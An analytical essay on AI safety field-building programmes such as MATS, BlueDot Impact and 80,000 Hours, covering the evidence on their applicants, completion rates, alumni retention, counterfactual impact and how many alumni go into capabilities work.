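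About a quarter of the applicants to MATS 10.0 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 of them and reports that mentors ranked 15.2%, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Among people who reached the final stage on the empirical track, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a gap of 11.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 in the whole pool. These figures don't support the paper's commentary, which attributes most of the overall gap to the early stages and claims that mentors saw little difference between the two groups.

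Returning applicants may well do better because they have improved between attempts or learned how to fill in the form. But the least promising people may also give up after one rejection, which would raise the success rate of returning applicants even if nobody had improved. Because people reapply, adding up the applicants in each cohort would overstate how many people have ever applied.

MATS doesn't require previous experience in AI safety, and long lists of courses and programmes don't seem to help applicants much. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants reported barely distinguished those whom mentors ranked from the rest, but references were more informative. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to being ranked than any other kind, while references from government tended to be linked to lower chances. A good reference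 may reflect good work, but it is much harder to get for someone who doesn't know people in the field.

BlueDot Impact judged that only 18 of the 342 people it accepted in 2022 were already working on AI safety. For its flagship course, it now looks for people who are "already taking action", for instance by applying for roles, going to events, writing or building things. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who sent in three-word applications, and accepted people with more modest titles who were clearly making progress. Dozens of applicants in every round say they plan to "apply for fellowships", which BlueDot considers too vague.

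This is a sensible way to fill a discussion group, but people who already go to events and apply for jobs are the most likely to enter the field without the course. If BlueDot gets better at picking them, more of its graduates will work in AI safety even if the course makes no more difference than before.

### Are the extra applicants any good?

The clearest evidence comes from a survey in which 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful its job board was for finding candidates. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of the top candidates came from the board. The number of weaker candidates from the board had grown since 2024, which 80,000 Hours described as "some quality dilution", but the organisations' median satisfaction score stayed at 8 out of 10.

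These results are compatible. Suppose an employer used to get 50 applicants from the board, five of them strong, and now gets 100, of whom five are strong. The average applicant is worse, but the employer has the same number of strong candidates to choose from and more applications to read. The survey doesn't show whether the number of strong candidates rose, fell or stayed the same. Half the organisations are missing from the results, so non-response bias may have made the board look better than it is. The board also covers fields other than AI safety.

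Clicks per vacancy on the board rose from 81 in 2020 to 175 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of vacancies it published grew from 1,820 to 5,498, and total clicks grew from about 147,000 to 962,000. Clicking takes little effort, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people applied or how suitable they were.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the AI safety field seems to be growing by about 25% a year, much more slowly than applications to MATS. Hiring managers tell him that they need staff and have the money to hire them, but can't find enough people who meet their standard, especially people who could soon manage others. If that is right, a message that brings in thousands more beginners won't ease the shortage much for several years, and will increase competition for junior places.

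### What applicants believe

None of the three organisations appears to have published its applicants' timelines, risk estimates or reasons for applying, though they do ask about some of this. The closest published data come from an exercise in which applicants to MATS 10.0 put AI risks in order. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

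The exercise tests whether applicants agree with MATS about which risks matter most, but not how likely or how near they think those risks are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could give identical answers. A well-read applicant might also guess the order MATS wanted. If MATS used the score to screen applicants, that screening explains some of the gap between the top and bottom fifths.

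Agreement wasn't essential either. About 40 of the 188 or so applicants with a score whom mentors ranked came from the bottom two-fifths.

One critic claimed that half of MATS fellows couldn't really explain, by the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's side replied that this was wrong, but agreed that fellows probably spend much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than fellows did three years earlier. Both sides relied on their impressions of people they had met, which were less useful than a short anonymous questionnaire would have been.

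Without data on beliefs, it's also hard to explain any change in them. Suppose this year's fellows expect AGI much sooner than the fellows of 2022 did. Everyone's forecasts may have become shorter, urgent messages may have attracted more people who already had short timelines, or mentors may now prefer such people. To separate these explanations, a programme would need to compare the beliefs of its fellows, its rejected applicants and similar people who never applied.

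BlueDot tells people to ask themselves, before they apply, whether they have a specific reason to take the course now and whether they will act on it fully within six months. People who follow this advice and answer no will probably not apply. Those on the course would then seem to be in a hurry even if the teaching had not made them so.

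## Who finishes?

A programme can define finishing as continued attendance, earning a certificate or submitting a project, and the choice can double or halve its completion rate. The best-documented example is the alignment course that BlueDot Impact began in March 2024. It had an introductory session and seven weekly taught sessions, followed by four sessions for participants' own projects. Adam Jones, who helped run the course, published several reviews of it.

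Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 74% of participants attended the last taught session and 36% submitted a project. Some participants did the project but met their facilitator privately instead of meeting with the group, so attendance understates how many were still active.

BlueDot's rules for certificates have varied too. Jones (2024) explained in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that people on the March course could earn one by attending almost all the taught sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot Impact promised a certificate to people who submitted a project on its *AI Governance Course*, which ran the following month. People on the five-day version, *AI Governance Fast-Track*, had to attend all five discussions and do the required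 independent learning. Someone who attended every session but submitted no project could therefore get a certificate on the alignment course but not on the longer governance course.

| March 2024 alignment course | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Attended the first meeting | 93% |
| Attended the last taught session | 74% |
| Attended the first project session | 54% |
| Attended the last project session | 39% |
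| Submitted a project | 36% |
| Missed at most one session | About 30% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 15% |

BlueDot could truthfully have said that about three-quarters of people finished this course, or about a third. The 15% measures success more than finishing, because Jones wanted novel work that would be useful to other people. Jones also put the average drop-out rate at 17%. Since 26% weren't at the last taught session, people could evidently miss it without counting as drop-outs.

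### From March to June 2024

BlueDot ran the course again from June to October. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that attendance at session 8 fell from 71% to 67% of participants, while the share who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%. Staff also judged a larger share of the projects to be high-quality, so the share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%. Jones does not give headcounts.

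The 71% doesn't match Jones's earlier review, which gave 74% for session 7 in March and 54% for session 8. BlueDot added a taught session for June, so session 8 was the last taught session in June but the first project session in March. The 71% is probably a revised figure for the last taught session in March. In that case, attendance at the last taught session fell by 4 percentage points between March and June, or by 7 if the original 74% was right. If the 54% is the correct comparison, attendance at session 8 rose.

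Jones thought the extra week had probably caused the drop. It may have contributed, but attendance in March fell only from 75% to 74% between the last two taught sessions, so one more session shouldn't have made much difference. The June course also ran through the summer holidays in Europe and North America.

BlueDot had a better explanation for the rise in projects, which was that it had changed how it ran the project phase. In March it had put people into new groups for that phase, and participants and facilitators complained. One facilitator said the original groups had formed a bond that would have kept people involved. In June, BlueDot kept the groups together and gave people templates for proposing and writing up a project, examples of good past work, and weekly check-ins on their goals. Jones wasn't sure which of these changes had helped. BlueDot had also changed its application form,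 so it may have admitted people who were more likely to finish.

Both courses did much better than the one in early 2023, when an estimated 44% attended the last taught session and 17% submitted a project. Jones also compared the March course with eight-week online courses in general, which usually have completion rates of 2–15%. That comparison makes BlueDot look better than it should, because anyone can join a typical online course, whereas BlueDot chose its participants, put them in small groups with a facilitator and removed people who missed two sessions in a row. A fairer comparison is with BlueDot's pandemics course of October 2023, where 62% attended the last taught session and 25% submitted a project.

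BlueDot Impact doesn't appear to have published completion rates for its courses in 2025 or 2026. Its total of over 10,000 people "trained" could include some who left after a week. It has also used "graduated" loosely. Around the start of 2024, it claimed over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, but it also said it hadn't been tracking attendance at the beginning of 2023. The figures for 2024 are a poor guide to the present courses, because five days of intensive study give people much less time to drop out than several months of evenings do.

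### Who kept coming

In March 2024, professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5 (Jones, 2024, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). Undergraduates missed an average of 3.2 scheduled sessions and professionals 1.8. Jones suggested that professionals have more regular timetables, and that those who choose an online course may be unusually serious about it. Much of the attendance gap between professionals and undergraduates came from people who never attended. Without them, professionals averaged 8.5 sessions and undergraduates 7.6.

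Good attendance and good projects didn't always go together. PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project (27%), and postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Professors probably had less time, or less reason to want a beginner's project, since they're unlikely to be worse at research than their students.

Of the people who came through LinkedIn advertisements, 33% dropped out, compared with 7% of those who found the course through a search engine. BlueDot rejected many applicants who came from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that had recommended the course, but 45% of those it accepted missed no more than one session. Some of these groups were very small, so one or two people could change a percentage considerably.

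Jones also tested whether BlueDot's assessment of an application predicted how the applicant did on the course. Staff scored each application on several criteria, then gave it an overall rating from "strong no" to "strong yes". BlueDot usually accepted people rated "weak yes" or "strong yes", and accepted some rated "neutral".

| Outcome on the course | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
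| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |

Only the difference in recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, and Jones tested three outcomes, so this is fairly weak evidence. The other two results don't prove that the rating was useless. If there were 200 people in each group (an invented number), the "strong yes" group could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 percentage points less likely to 7 points more likely than the others to be highly engaged.

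The rating combined several things, including how clearly people explained their plans, so it wasn't purely a test of enthusiasm. Jones found in interviews that the "strong yes" participants were often keener to learn and to get into AI safety. But they were also often busier, and some didn't feel they needed a project because their job already involved similar work. Jones thought these two effects might have cancelled out. If so, motivation could make a real difference to whether somebody finishes and still not show up in the table.

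The comparison also leaves out everyone BlueDot rejected. It shows that staff couldn't reliably pick out the most engaged of the people they had accepted, but that is much harder than telling engaged people apart from applicants who would have left after the first session.

People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants", which Jones saw as some further sign that the ratings worked. This comparison is partly circular because Jones counted everybody with a "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever they went on to do. That automatically lowers the share of "neutral" people in the group.

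None of this tests whether people who expected AGI soon were more likely to finish. After BlueDot's June course, Jones wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and blamed the session that introduced alignment. Half of the participants still submitted a project, so people can evidently finish a course like this without being fully persuaded of the danger.

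### Why people leave

BlueDot's reviews include many complaints but don't break down why people left. After the March course, BlueDot surveyed everyone it had accepted, including those who had dropped out, and asked what hadn't been great. The most common complaint, in 16% of responses, was about the course website, which was slow and sometimes lost people's answers to exercises. Only 3% mentioned the workload or inaccurate reading times, and 1% thought the course focused too much on careers.

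Non-response bias could easily make the workload look less important than it was, because people who ran out of time for the course are also the least likely to have time for a survey. And a slow website may annoy a participant every week without making them consider quitting.

Some drop-out causes more drop-out. As people left in June, some groups became so small that BlueDot had to break them up and move the remaining members, often to a different time of the week, which frustrated participants and facilitators. In March, a faulty automatic system removed some people who should have stayed. Several participants in June thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial project.

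Others had reasons unrelated to the course, such as illness or a family emergency. Jones also knew of a couple of people who had skipped the project to prioritize other AI safety work, particularly people already in senior roles. Some people who don't finish can therefore count as successes. If timelines are short, a participant who leaves in the fourth week to start a relevant job has done what BlueDot wants.

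### Full-time fellowships

A MATS fellow has much stronger reasons to stay than someone on a BlueDot course. MATS pays its fellows and houses them, and many will have moved city or left a job to take part. A BlueDot participant can drop out without losing money. BlueDot considered charging for its courses but decided not to, partly because several potentially strong participants, especially students and civil servants, said the cost would put them off. A fellow who finishes therefore hasn't necessarily shown more commitment than a BlueDot participant who drops out.

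MATS doesn't seem to publish a completion rate for its main programme. The closest figure is the number of people who join its extension, in which fellows continue their research for several more months. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports 60 scholars in the main programme, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Kidd and colleagues (2024), reports 63 in the next one. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 26 people took part in the extension after the summer programme and 36 in the one after the winter programme. If everyone in each extension came from the programme just before it, the share who continued rose from 43% to 57%.

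The share of fellows who continue to the extension may have kept rising. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a list of former fellows that records the latest phase each person took part in. That phase was the extension for 49% of those listed from the winter 2023–24 cohort and 78% of those from summer 2025. But the list has only 25 of the 36 people from the spring 2024 extension recorded under it, so some of the increase may come from better records.

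An extension rate can understate completion, because a fellow who finishes the main programme and takes a job counts as not having continued. The fellows who do continue are productive. Of the MATS scholars in the spring 2024 extension, 75% published their results as a paper, a blog post or code. By comparison, 50% of BlueDot's June participants submitted a project, but they had about 20 hours, whereas the MATS scholars had worked full time for months.

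Other fellowships also tend to report how many people took part. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that a record 74 people took part in its full-time three-month fellowship that year.

### Predicting who does well at MATS

MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on their technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77% of those they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team.

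MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether information from applications predicts these ratings in three cohorts. It measures how much of the variation in ratings the applications explain, from 0% (no help in predicting them) to 100% (perfect prediction).

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 57 | 8% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 67 | 34% |
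| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 55 | 26% |

The commentary says that applications explain less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. But the cohort figures overstate how much the applications explain, because a statistical model with several inputs and few people will find patterns in noise. If the model for cohort 7.0 had five inputs, as the description suggests, random numbers would have explained about 9% on average, slightly more than the applications did. For the two later cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence, making about nine inputs. Random numbers would then have explained about 14% and 17%, less than the applications did, so those applications probably contained some useful information.

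A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one on a standard coding test 70–78% of the time, but among fellows the scores had surprisingly little connection with mentors' ratings. MATS takes this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight, which may be premature. If MATS admitted weak coders only when they were impressive in some other way, coding ability could appear useless among fellows even though it helps with the research. The comparison of BlueDot's "strong yes" participants with the others has the same weakness.

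Applications predict later publications moderately well. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, models based on applications identified the one who published 72–78% of the time. However, MATS tested each model on the same fellows it was built from, and one cohort had only 21 fellows. In the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' publication records, those scores helped predictions the most, which largely means that people who had published before did so again.

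Reviewers in those two cohorts also scored applicants' motivation to work on AI safety. MATS's conclusions list research independence and publication record as useful signs, but not motivation. Even a clear link between motivation and mentors' ratings would be hard to interpret, because a single general impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four things mentors rate. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's research will probably also rate the fellow's commitment highly.

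## Who is still working in the field years later?

Programmes have usually checked on their former participants once, between a few months and about two years after they took part. The percentages still working in the field look high, but some figures include only people who answered a survey, and others were collected before participants had much time to leave.

### MATS's first four programmes

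In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS added the two groups together to report that 78% were working on alignment.

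The independent research category includes people with a year's funding, and presumably also people who run a few experiments between job applications. The 49% figure is the one to use for the share of respondents who had a job or internship in the field.

The survey also had a response rate of only 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of these, 56 confirmed that they were doing alignment work and 85 didn't answer, so the true share doing alignment work depends on what those 85 were doing.

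| Share of the 85 non-respondents doing alignment work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 57% |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The first and last rows are limits, and both are very unlikely. The true figure was probably below 78%, because someone who has gone into finance has less reason to answer a survey from MATS than someone who hopes to work with its mentors again, though busy researchers ignore emails too. If MATS had telephoned even 20 of the non-respondents, it would have had a much better idea of which row was closest. For jobs and internships alone, the limits are 22% and 76%.

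### A job now and a job in five years

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. The results are in the same set of documents as the selection figures for summer 2026. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The table groups respondents by the last programme they took part in, including its extension, and shows numbers of people calculated from percentages.

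| Last programme | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | Published something since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 23 | 17 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 32 | 12 |
| Total | 106 | 101 | 68 |

On these numbers, 95% of respondents were at an AI safety organisation. That doesn't match the written summary beside them, which gives "50–80%+", and another column in the same data makes it harder to trust. That column lists 86 of the 106 at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI), including all 18 people in the extension that followed the summer 2025 programme. Those 18 had barely started the extension, if at all. A year earlier, the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* had found no clear case of a scholar who planned to join a frontier lab and then did, although most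 were aiming for one. The columns may well record a looser connection than employment.

Even if the 95% is right, it mostly measures whether people found a position soon after the programme, because 63 of the 106 respondents had last taken part in one of the two most recent programmes. It is too early to know whether a fellow who finished in August and was at a safety organisation in September will stay. Time affects the publication figures more obviously. Only 36% of the summer 2025 group had published anything since MATS, compared with 85% of the two oldest groups, but the older groups have had longer to publish, so the gap doesn't show that they were more productive.

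Only the two oldest groups could show retention, and they include just 20 of the 123 scholars in those two MATS programmes. With 18 confirmed at safety organisations, the true share of the 123 working at such organisations could be anywhere from 15% to 98%. This range doesn't account for a few people who may have returned for a later programme and been counted there.

Growth makes this worse. Suppose that 90% of people are in the field in the first year after a programme, then 80% in the second year, 70% in the third, 60% in the fourth and 50% in the fifth. If the programme takes the same number of people each year, 70% of its alumni from those five years are in the field. If it doubles its intake every year, the figure is 82%, because more than half of its alumni left within the past year. A programme that loses half its people within five years could therefore honestly report that more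 than four-fifths of them are still there. (These numbers are invented, and MATS hasn't doubled every year, but it has grown quickly.)

MATS has changed which alumni its headline figure covers. When it invited applications in autumn 2025, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. That cut-off sensibly excluded people who had only just finished. Its call for summer 2026 applied the figure of about 80% to all alumni and reported 446 fellows so far. By September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* had lowered the figure to 75%, and the number of participants had risen to 631.

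The drop from 80% to 75% could mean that people are leaving, or that recent fellows are finding it harder to get work. If MATS counts all participants as alumni and 80% of the first 446 are still in the field, then 63% of the next 185 must be in it. If instead 80% of the newcomers are in the field, the older group's share must have fallen to about 73%. The change in wording from "AI safety/security" to "AI alignment, transparency, and security" may also have excluded some people from the count. A breakdown by year would settle which explanation is right.

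In autumn 2025, 75 of the 98 researchers in the latest MATS programme were continuing in a six-month extension. MATS now offers 6 to 12 months of further funding and accepts over 80% of fellows for it. These people are in one sense working in the field, but if MATS counts them, its figures include some alumni who are still there a year later because MATS is paying them.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

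BlueDot Impact used a better method to follow up the 342 people it offered places on its 2022 alignment course. In early 2024 it sent out a survey and also searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It found 123 people (36%) working on AI safety roughly full time. By its own estimate, 18 of the 342 (5%) were already in the field when they applied.

BlueDot counted everyone it had accepted, including people who never finished and people who didn't answer the survey. Its 36% therefore reflects a much stricter standard than MATS's 78%, though it happens to equal the lowest possible figure for MATS. Looking people up online also introduces errors. BlueDot would probably have missed an engineer who worked on safety at a company but listed the job only as "software engineer", and it may have counted people who had left the field without updating their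 profiles. It also had an incentive to classify work as safety work. Still, this method reduces the risk that people who left the field are missing from the results.

The 36% figure reflects both entry and retention. Someone who joined a safety team in late 2022 and left a year later would count the same as someone who never joined, so the figure can't show how long people stay.

### Would they have come anyway?

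BlueDot subtracted the 18 from the 123 to get 105 additional people, then divided them by what they had written on their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they had other plans or none. BlueDot compared those plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not have been in the field without the course. The other 85 had wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot classed them as accelerated because they said the course had helped them find useful roles sooner and do more in them.

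The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That comes to about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional workers, but £7,500 for each of the 20 counterfactual entrants. Both figures are small compared with a researcher's salary. Neither includes participants' time or what other programmes later spent on the same people.

BlueDot was right to use the application forms, because people filled them in before the course and so weren't relying on memory to describe their earlier plans. But someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 might have become interested anyway. ChatGPT came out that November, and a great many people started thinking about AI for the first time. BlueDot also wrote "most of the 20" in its analysis but counted all 20 in its conclusion. If "most" meant only 11, the cost per counterfactual entrant rises to about £13,700.

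The count of counterfactual entrants could also be too low, because the 85 had only tentative plans, and many people never carry out such plans. If a fifth of the 85 would have done something else without the course, it produced 37 counterfactual entrants at about £4,100 each.

BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants it turned down as a comparison group by looking them up in the same way. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the difference between the groups would have exaggerated the effect of the course. But if 30% of the rejected applicants had also been working on AI safety by 2024, it would have been hard to give the course much credit for the 36%.

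Accelerated entrants, who would have joined the field anyway, matter more if timelines are short. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months sooner, it added 42.5 years of work in total. If 20 years of useful work remain, the 20 counterfactual entrants add 400 years, and the acceleration is a minor benefit. If five years remain, they add 100, and if two remain, they add 40, slightly less than the 42.5 from acceleration. So a recruiter who expects AGI within a couple of years should probably spend less effort persuading newcomers and more speeding up people who are already on their way.

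The division into counterfactual and accelerated entrants also misses some of a programme's effects. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. BlueDot's method would count him as accelerated when he joined MATS in early 2023. But he later founded Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and he says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, where he developed the agenda and met its first members. MATS reports that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded an active AI safety or security start-up. One founder who would have been in the field anyway might matter more than several counterfactual entrants. Hobbhahn's account is a testimonial,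 though, and MATS naturally chooses those from its successes.

Funders have tried to find out what causes people to enter the field by asking them in retrospect. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The survey asked them to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team funded. The grantmaker acknowledges that some respondents came through those same programmes, and that a survey from Coefficient Giving may have made people think of its grantees.

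This is decent evidence that the programmes influenced people who are now in the field. It can't measure retention, because people who joined and then left were much less likely to be in the sample. If a programme persuaded 100 people to enter and 90 left within a year, the remaining 10 could all truthfully name it as a major influence. A respondent who names a programme may also mean only that it helped them enter the field sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and the GovAI fellowship with starting his career, but thinks he would probably have entered the field eventually without them.

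### Counting arrivals

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The meaning of this placement figure depends on who counts as a graduate and which roles count as impactful.

It's likely that either the 25% covers only some of BlueDot's alumni, such as people who earned a certificate or graduates of recent courses, or "impactful roles" includes fellowships, part-time work and jobs outside AI safety. If a quarter of all its 10,000 or more alumni had taken full-time AI safety jobs, that would be at least 2,500 people, a very large part of a field of only a few thousand.

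For a newcomer, it also matters how many of the 25% already had such a role. Someone who takes the course while working at one safety organisation and moves to another three months later counts as having landed a role within six months. BlueDot's study of the 2022 course subtracted the people who were already in the field. Even with that subtraction, the new figure wouldn't be comparable with that study's, which covers people who were in the field after two years rather than roles found within six months.

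80,000 Hours counts placements too, mostly from its job board. It knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through the board in 2024 and 40 in the first part of 2025, counting volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It later surveyed 91 organisations and found about 181 new placements. Its running total since 2018 also includes contract work, scholarships and fellowships such as MATS.

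All of these are entries, and not all of them are into AI safety. Someone who finds MATS through the job board, and later finds a research job through the board, could count as two placements. Someone who takes a job and resigns after four months still counts as a placement.

80,000 Hours makes a more careful causal claim about its headhunting service. In the first half of 2025, it identified 15 cases in which someone took a role that likely wouldn't otherwise have been filled. Each hire was someone the organisation hadn't been considering and who hadn't applied by any other route. This is good evidence that the organisation wouldn't otherwise have hired that person, but weaker evidence that the post would have stayed empty, since the runner-up might have got it. It also doesn't show that the person was new to the field. By 2025, 80,000 Hours had done 491 searches since restarting the service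 and knew of 24 placements on which the searches had some effect. In the last quarter of that year it reported 647 "strong new leads", but a lead is only someone a hiring manager contacted for the first time.

### Six hundred LinkedIn profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the broadest count, and Clay is outside the programmes. It covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships that Clay thought could lead straight to a job. About a third had been at MATS, and the next-largest groups came from GovAI and ERA, another research fellowship.

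Clay's early estimate was that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, close to MATS's figure. He used AI tools to extract the data, then decided case by case who counted. When a commenter asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication.

The sample probably makes the figure too high. It includes people still on a fellowship, who are all in the field by definition, but this doesn't change the figure much. If 100 of the 647 were current fellows (an invented number), the share among the rest would be 76%. Using LinkedIn could matter more, because Clay could find only people who had listed the fellowship on their profile. Someone who has become a product manager has less reason to list three months of alignment research than someone applying to safety organisations. The sample's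 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows MATS counted in its call for summer 2026.

He also looked at how often people did more than one fellowship.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
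| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

In all, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth went on to another, since none of these programmes was designed to be much more senior than the rest. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship pays people while they change careers and some will need six months instead of three.

Both could be right about different people. One person might take a second fellowship to move from theory to policy, and another because nobody has offered them a job. A count of people "still working in AI safety" would probably include both. The true rate of repeat fellowships is probably higher than 11%, because people who had just finished one hadn't had time to start another, and people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

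The details need some caution because Clay lists nine links between GovAI and IAPS, an AI policy institute with its own fellowship, but records only four IAPS fellows who had done any other fellowship.

### Do safety programmes supply capabilities researchers?

Training people in AI safety also makes them more attractive to companies that want to build more powerful AI. Critics worry that recruitment therefore adds to capabilities work (research that makes AI systems more powerful) and so brings AGI closer. If they are right, losing a safety researcher to capabilities work may be worse than losing one to another industry, because it would also leave everyone else less time before AGI.

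MATS answered this in 2023. Its median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and MATS believed that most of its scholars would have ended up working in AI anyway. It advertised mainly through AI safety channels, paid much less than an industry internship, and required applicants to engage seriously with safety questions. It also argued that adding one typical scholar to safety research would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because safety was more neglected and most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". On that basis, even a cohort that produced one to five capabilities researchers would do far more good than harm.

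The point about scholars' backgrounds is reasonable, but a doctoral student who would have worked in AI anyway may still get a better job, or do it better, after MATS. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs, both of which a team that trains larger models would value.

The comparison with people who make image generators is also weaker for MATS than for a general computer science course. MATS fellows work on language models with some of the field's best-known researchers, so those who go into capabilities work may well be much more useful to a leading AI company than the typical researcher in MATS's comparison.

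In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities. Somebody at MATS later wrote that its longer-term career data showed eight alumni employed in safety for every one in capabilities. If 75% of alumni are in safety, that ratio puts about 9% in capabilities, or nearly 60 of 631. The survey figure greatly understates how many alumni go into capabilities, perhaps because people working there were less willing to answer or because more alumni have moved there since.

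Clay's estimate falls between the two. He said 4.5% of his alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. That figure could include people who don't do capabilities research, such as a lawyer at OpenAI, and it leaves out people who do capabilities work at smaller companies.

If everything else is equal, a programme that produces eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher does more good than harm unless each capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. The person at MATS thought the balance was far more favourable than this. They put the break-even point at about 100 new capabilities researchers for each new safety researcher, though they didn't think 10 was a crazy figure. MATS gave a figure of five to ten in 2023, so these estimates depend heavily on judgement.

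The ratio also shows only where people ended up, while the argument is about what MATS changed. Suppose that of 90 alumni, 80 work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If 60 of the 80 and 2 of the 10 would have done the same kind of work without MATS, the programme added 20 people to safety and 8 to capabilities, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. But if many of the 80 would otherwise have gone into capabilities, MATS has slowed that work by drawing them away. Nobody has the data to tell which case applies.

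One defender of MATS argued that a programme adding equal numbers of capabilities and safety researchers would still improve the ratio between them. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The numbers were hypothetical, and the defender thought an even split was very pessimistic. But the argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the extra 500 capabilities researchers bring AGI forward by a year, there are more safety researchers but they have a year less to work.

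A critic in the same discussion objected to the categories themselves, arguing that much alignment work makes today's AI systems more reliable and therefore more useful and easier to sell. If those methods fail on much more powerful systems, the researchers will have sped up development without making those systems any safer. The critic no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but still thought it could apply to some work that MATS counts as safety. On that view, a programme might be making things worse even if all its alumni stayed in safety, and an employment survey could not detect this.

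### Following everyone for five years

A programme could record what everyone it admitted, including those who didn't finish, was doing after six months and then once a year for five years. It could look people up, as BlueDot did, and phone those it couldn't find. The record would list safety jobs, independent research, further fellowships, capabilities work, other work and unknown cases separately, so that readers who disagreed with the programme about what counts as working in the field could calculate their own totals.

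The most immediate gain would be fewer people whose outcomes are unknown. If a programme admitted 120 people, traced 110 of them and found 75 in safety jobs, the true share would be between 62.5% and 71%, depending on the other 10. The corresponding range from MATS's 2024 survey was 36% to 90%.

Repeated checks would also show when people leave. One programme might have 90% of its people in the field after six months and 50% after five years, while another had 60% and then 55%. The first would look much better at six months, but the second would have kept a larger share of its people after five years. If most people left the first programme's field just as their grants ran out, its organisers would know to look for longer funding. If most left after two years in a job, the organisers would need to look for another cause.

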